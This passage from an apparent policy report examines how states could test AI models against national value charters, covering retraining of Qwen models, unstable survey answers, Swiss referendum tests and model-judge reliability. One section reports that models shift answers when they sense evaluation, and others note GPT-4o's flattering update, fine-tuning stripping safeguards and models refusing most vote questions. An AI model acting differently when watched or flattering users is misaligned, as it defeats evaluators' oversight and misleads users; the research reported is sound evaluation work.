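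### Starting with somebody else's model

Few countries will train a large model from scratch as Switzerland did. Most will adapt an existing one, and the best models available for download are Chinese. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters, working with Imperial College London, retrained two of Alibaba's Qwen models for legal, tax and journalistic work. The final training run for the larger model cost less than $450,000, although the team put the total cost of development at about $40 million.

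They also aligned the models with their own written constitutions at several stages of training. On their test of political neutrality, the larger model improved a great deal. They report results, too, for Snowdon, a version of the same Qwen model that they retrained specifically to change its values:

| Model | Political neutrality | Robustness | Adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, the original | 51.5 | 66.7 | 95.9 |
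| Snowdon-1.0-Large | 85.3 | 42.2 | 78.8 |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 97.3 | 60.3 | 93.4 |

So a fairly small team can greatly change how a foreign model handles politics. Not every Chinese model scored as low as the original Qwen, since GLM-5.2 scored 91.0 without any retraining by this team. The other two columns, which measure safety, suggest that retraining a model's values can make it less safe. Snowdon did much worse than the original on both, and Thomson recovered most of the loss.

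A high score for neutrality doesn't establish that a model follows the rest of a constitution. Chen and colleagues describe their alignment work as substantial progress, subject to the current limitations of AI alignment, which is not a guarantee that the model will follow the text. They also acknowledge that they had no control over the data Alibaba used for the original model.

Some of what a model learned from those data can survive retraining. Ito and Takaguchi found Chinese political positions in some Japanese models derived from Chinese ones, and Ozerov found them in some retrained versions of Qwen. A developer who adapts a model to a new language or profession may never ask it about Taiwan, and so may not notice these positions.

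Apertus is less exposed because the Swiss team controlled its pretraining. But Llama and Qwen models, which were developed abroad, wrote many of the answers it was trained on. Qwen also classified which questions were controversial and rated how well each answer fitted the charter.

### After the model leaves the laboratory

The people who run Apertus can change its behaviour through the system prompt, without any training. The developers recommend a prompt that includes a summary of the charter, so a school or company that uses it includes the Swiss values in every conversation. One that writes its own prompt may leave them out, and whether the model follows them then depends on its training alone. An official who tests Apertus with the recommended prompt could easily overestimate how much of the charter it has learned.

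A model's behavior can also vary by language. When testers asked the first Apertus to confirm dangerous medical claims, it generally resisted, but less well in languages with little training text. One of Switzerland's four national languages, Romansh, has only about 60,000 speakers. A charter that promises respect for linguistic diversity should work equally well in all four languages, so the model needs to be tested in each one.

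Other developers can also retrain the model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues accept that further training can remove the safeguards in any downloadable model, and they leave whoever runs the service to guard against deliberate manipulation. Version 1.5 requires users to agree to an acceptable-use policy before downloading, but the policy can't stop them from changing the model.

Most changes will be well-intentioned. A hospital might fine-tune Apertus on its own records to make it better at writing discharge letters, and unknowingly make it less cautious about giving medical advice. In the SATW interview *Ethics cannot be an afterthought*, University of Zurich ethicist Ning Wang calls every such adaptation a potential point of "ethical drift" and recommends continuous auditing instead of a single certificate. For Apertus, this would mean testing the model against the charter after each round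 of fine-tuning, using the hospital's system prompt and the language its patients and staff will use.

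## How could a state tell whether a model holds the values?

Someone has to decide what counts as evidence before an auditor can test Apertus against its charter or a ministry can test any model against its own list of values. A model may describe the values correctly, express agreement with them when asked, or act on them in a particular case. It may also do all of this in a test but behave differently once the public is using it.

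### Exam questions about the Party

Chinese developers often test their models on C-Eval and CMMLU, two large sets of multiple-choice questions in Chinese. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group, found that many of the questions come from real exam papers. The tests cover subjects from literature to traffic rules, as well as Marxism, Mao Zedong Thought and the nature of patriotism. In one question about the only source of Hong Kong's high degree of autonomy, the approved answer is authorisation by the central government. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent all report scores in the 80s or 90s.

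University researchers seem to have compiled both sets. Neither has legal force, unlike the question banks that companies must write under the Chinese standard. Each question has an answer key, so the tests are cheap to run and don't need a judge. They can also expose a weakness, since a model that can't identify what the Party means by democracy can hardly apply that meaning.

A high score on a test like C-Eval is poor evidence that a model holds the values. According to C-Eval's report, ChatGPT did better on Party ideology than a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu, presumably because ChatGPT was better at exams. Developers can also raise scores by training on published questions, and a user on one Chinese forum claims that cheating on C-Eval is easy.

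### Asking for the model's opinions

To study the values a model expresses, researchers often give it questions from international surveys, such as how important God is in the respondent's life, and look for the country whose people gave the most similar answers. The Swiss or Russian government could use this method to check whether a model's answers were close enough to those of its own people.

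Trivial changes to survey questions can change a model's answers. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 survey questions to five leading models. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries (one standard deviation), which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also told the models to answer as people from a particular country would. Even when software had optimised the prompts for this task, the models' answers were almost twice as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other.

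Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured this instability in 12 models. They asked ten survey questions with 30 different sets of instructions, and also repeated the questions without changing anything. For each model and question they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread from repetition + spread from rewording) / spread between models

The noise was larger than the typical difference between models (a ratio above 1) in 49 of 117 cases (42%). For the question about national pride, the closest to patriotism, this was true of seven of the 11 models that answered. Changing the tone of the instructions moved one model 2.4 units on a map of national cultures, which is comparable to the distance between real countries.

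Most of these models were small, and Nguyen and Ahmad asked everything in English, so a large model might be steadier in its main language. But GPT-4o, one of the larger models, had a ratio above 1 on six of the ten questions. The ratio can also be high because the models nearly agree with each other. AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused to answer the question about national pride, which would leave a ministry with no score for patriotism.

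### When the model may say "it depends"

A model's answers depend on the options it is given as well as on the wording of the question. Earlier researchers had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on the country. Khan and colleagues reproduced such a ranking when they made the model choose between countries, but when they let it answer that it had no preference, it gave that answer for every pair of the 11 countries they tested.

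The same problem affects attempts to compare what models say with what they choose, which economists call stated and revealed preferences. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, and used the answers to rank 16 values such as truthfulness and privacy. It then made a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order.

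| When the model could answer "equal" or "depends" | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|
| Never | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Only when asked about values in the abstract | Much higher for many models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| In the dilemmas as well | Near zero or negative for many models |

The models were the same throughout. In the second case, allowing neutral answers removed comparisons where a model had no firm preference. In the third, many models answered "depends" or "equal" to so many dilemmas that too few choices remained for a reliable ranking. A ministry's choice of which answers to allow could therefore determine whether it reports that a model acts on its stated values.

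"It depends" may also be the right answer, if values have to balance each other as Richardson argues the British ones do. A test that forces a choice would then produce a ranking that the model doesn't consistently use. A developer can't reliably make the model follow the ranking by putting it in the system prompt. When Mahajan and colleagues told each model to follow its own stated ranking, many models' choices matched it less well than before.

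### Forty-eight Swiss votes

A more realistic test uses decisions that citizens have had to make. Swiss voters receive an official booklet explaining each proposal in a national vote. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave nine models the official texts for 48 federal votes held between March 2021 and March 2026, and told them to answer yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time in the main version of the test, which left eight models.

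Barmettler compared their votes with answers to Smartvote, a questionnaire on policy that Swiss candidates complete before elections. All 66 models that usably completed the questionnaire came out left of the average member of parliament. For the eight models that also voted, the results were quite different on the real proposals:

| | Questionnaire | Federal votes |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a party's position (left to right) and the models' agreement with it | −0.77 | +0.34 |
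| Party favoured in a comparison of the Social Democrats with the centrist Die Mitte | Social Democrats, by 4 points | Die Mitte, by 22 points |

The correlation moved in the same direction for all eight models. Agreement fell by 37 percentage points with the Social Democrats, 33 with the Greens and only 6 with the centre-right FDP. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how far left it voted, although eight models are too few to rule out a connection.

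Two models seemed biased against change of any kind. Grok voted yes on three of the 48 proposals and Mistral on eight, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. The language of the question also affected the answers. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 98% of the votes, and Mistral on 50%. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German but 82% of the time in Romansh, not counting the 42% of Romansh questions it refused to answer.

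Barmettler suggests that models agree with progressive principles but become cautious when they see a specific bill. That is plausible, but the two tests also differed in other ways. The questionnaire allowed four answers while the votes allowed two, and the proposals that reach a national vote aren't a random sample of political questions. The main version of the voting test included only the booklet's short summary, though adding the background and arguments changed few votes.

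The models may also have memorised the results of the votes. GPT-5.4 voted with the public on 47 of the 48 proposals. Memory might also explain the shift towards the centre, because a model that repeated the results would agree most with the parties that usually win, though Barmettler argues that it can't. Votes held after a model's release are a better test. The models did not do significantly worse on these, but there were only a few of them.

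Even a perfect match with the results would not show that a model holds Swiss values. The closest of these votes was won with 50.4%, and the people who lost were as Swiss as those who won. A state would do better to ask the model to explain its vote and judge whether the explanation follows the charter.

### Marking free answers

Somebody has to mark those explanations. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, developed a way to do this for companies' own specifications:

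1. They divided texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 statements about how a model should behave.
2. GPT-4.1 wrote questions to test each statement, and the researchers kept 20 per statement, or 2,360 in all.
3. Sixteen models answered the questions.
4. Three model judges marked whether each answer complied with the statement.

A company's model should at least pass when another copy of the model grades it. On that test, Anthropic scored 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%.

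Flaws in the text caused some of the failures. OpenAI's specification told models to help prevent imminent harm but to give only generic advice. When a user asked how to resuscitate a friend lying unconscious beside a pool, the judges failed three models for explaining the steps.

The texts from Anthropic and Google had no examples, so the researchers added good and bad answers for the judges. For Anthropic's principle about freedom, equality and brotherhood, one question is whether civil liberties are really that important. The bad answer includes the claim that the most successful countries "prioritize collective harmony over individual rights". A Singaporean official might consider that a blunt version of "society above self". Judges who had seen this example would probably agree that such an answer fails, but they would agree because of the example rather than the word "freedom".

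To check the judges, Ahmed and colleagues had three people mark 60 answers. The kappa between the first person and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.152, and across all nine pairs of a person and a judge it ranged from −0.09 to 0.34. Agreement among the people was no higher, with kappas from −0.02 to 0.23. The researchers attribute the low values to most answers being compliant, which lowers kappa, as it did in the SWE-MISBEHAVIOR benchmark. They are probably at least partly right, but they don't report raw agreement, so a reader can't tell whether people and judges agreed on nearly everything or were close to guessing. When two raters both give every item the same mark, kappa is undefined (0 divided by 0), as happened on one of the eight measures in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026).

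Narrower rules seem to help people and model judges agree. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.86 between people and a model judge when both checked answers against rules written for particular scenarios.

OpenAI has since published its own test, with 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of its Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). Each prompt has a short note on what compliance means in that case, and the team checked these notes against sample answers that people had labelled. GPT-5 Thinking marks each answer five times, and the median is the final mark. Scores ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%.

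The notes are a good idea, and a state could write similar ones for its list. But OpenAI wrote the specification and the questions, trained the models and supplied the judge. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations come up in real use. Most of the prompts are simple, and there are fewer than three per clause.

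A test of national values would need harder cases, where the listed values would change the model's answer. Any polite assistant will decline to insult a religion, whether or not it was trained on those values. *Constitutional Adherence*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's method, describes a model that invents situations in which Claude's constitution calls for something different from what a generally well-behaved model would do. For Apertus, such cases might be questions where the charter's preference for local solutions and consensus would change the model's advice.

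### Does the model know it is a test?

Like people in a loyalty interview, models can change their answers when they are being assessed. In 2024, Salecha and colleagues gave language models personality questionnaires and varied how many questions each model saw at once. With more questions, the models could more easily infer that they were being assessed, and their answers shifted towards more attractive traits. In a later paper, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use much better than chance.

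A model trained on thousands of exam-style questions about patriotism may learn to give patriotic answers to such questions and little else, even without any intent to deceive.

One remedy is to disguise the test. Khan and colleagues had models rate job application letters rewritten in an individualist or collectivist tone, rather than asking them about individualism. But these ratings were unstable too, and for some values they changed a lot when the model had to give its reasons first. The test is less predictable if another model improvises the questions, but *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) warns that the results can depend on what the questioning model has been told.

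A state could estimate how much its official test overstates a model's performance by asking the model about the same disputes in two ways, once as obvious test questions and once in the style of real users' messages. If the model passed 95% of the first kind and 80% of the second, the official score would be about 15 points too high.

### Watching the model in use

Monitoring avoids this problem because the conversations are real. It can also catch changes after release, such as OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made GPT-4o flatter its users, contrary to the Model Spec. And it can find rare failures. If one conversation in 10,000 breaches the list, a test of 1,000 conversations will find no breaches about 90% of the time, while a service with a million conversations a day will produce about 100.

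A state that relies on complaints will miss departures from the values that users don't notice. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* points out that users may not realise a model has manipulated them. A pupil who gets a slanted account of a war is similarly unlikely to report it, whereas an organised campaign could send hundreds of complaints about one answer on the hijab. Officials could read private conversations instead, but that would intrude on the liberty that several states promise in their lists of national values.

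### What would make the result credible?

The American government already tests models for another state's political positions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, measures how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points a model's answers align with. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* scores that Chinese model at about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, so a check in English alone would have missed most of the effect. American models also need checking in both languages, since Ozerov found a smaller shift between the two languages in those models.

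A government may also have an interest in the outcome. When NIST published its evaluation of DeepSeek, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it made clear "that American AI dominates". The figures may be sound, but outsiders need some way to check them.

The compromise that would have suited Indonesia's test would also work here. The state would publish old cases with their marks and keep the next set hidden. NIST already uses unpublished tasks to measure models' abilities. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers also commit to their method in advance, so that nobody can pick the wording that gives the most convenient result.

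The state should use several judges, because Zhang and colleagues found that one can be much stricter than another. It also needs human raters, with enough from each minority to show whether a community consistently disagrees with the final mark.

The score should come with an error range. If a model passes on 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen questions, the 95% range is

0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000) ≈ 0.90 ± 0.02

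so its real pass rate on such questions is probably between 88% and 92%. A pass mark of 90% can't reliably separate models that close together. The range also leaves out disagreement between judges, so the state should report each judge's score as well. NIST publishes 95% ranges for models' hacking abilities, and the range for one Chinese model, Kimi K3, was wider because it came from a single set of 41 tasks.

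A developer whose model fails the test should be able to see the failed answers and have an independent body mark them again. Users who think the state has passed a slanted answer should also be able to have that body re-mark it.

Existing rules include little of this:

| | China | Russia (draft rules) | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden and published cases | Companies write their own questions and need not publish any | Published tasks only | No set questions |
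| Several judges | Checks by people and by software | Model judges, all run by one institute | Not required |
| Raters from minorities | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Error range | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Appeal | None in the standard | No special procedure reported | Ordinary procedures for contract disputes |

Cost doesn't explain the gaps. Ahmed and colleagues spent about $25 on model judges for their main comparisons and paid their human raters about $14 an hour. At that rate, having 15 people each mark 1,000 answers would cost about $3,600 if each answer took a minute. Governments may be more reluctant to publish the raters' disagreements than to pay for the ratings, since a developer or a religious minority could use those disagreements to challenge the official reading of the list.
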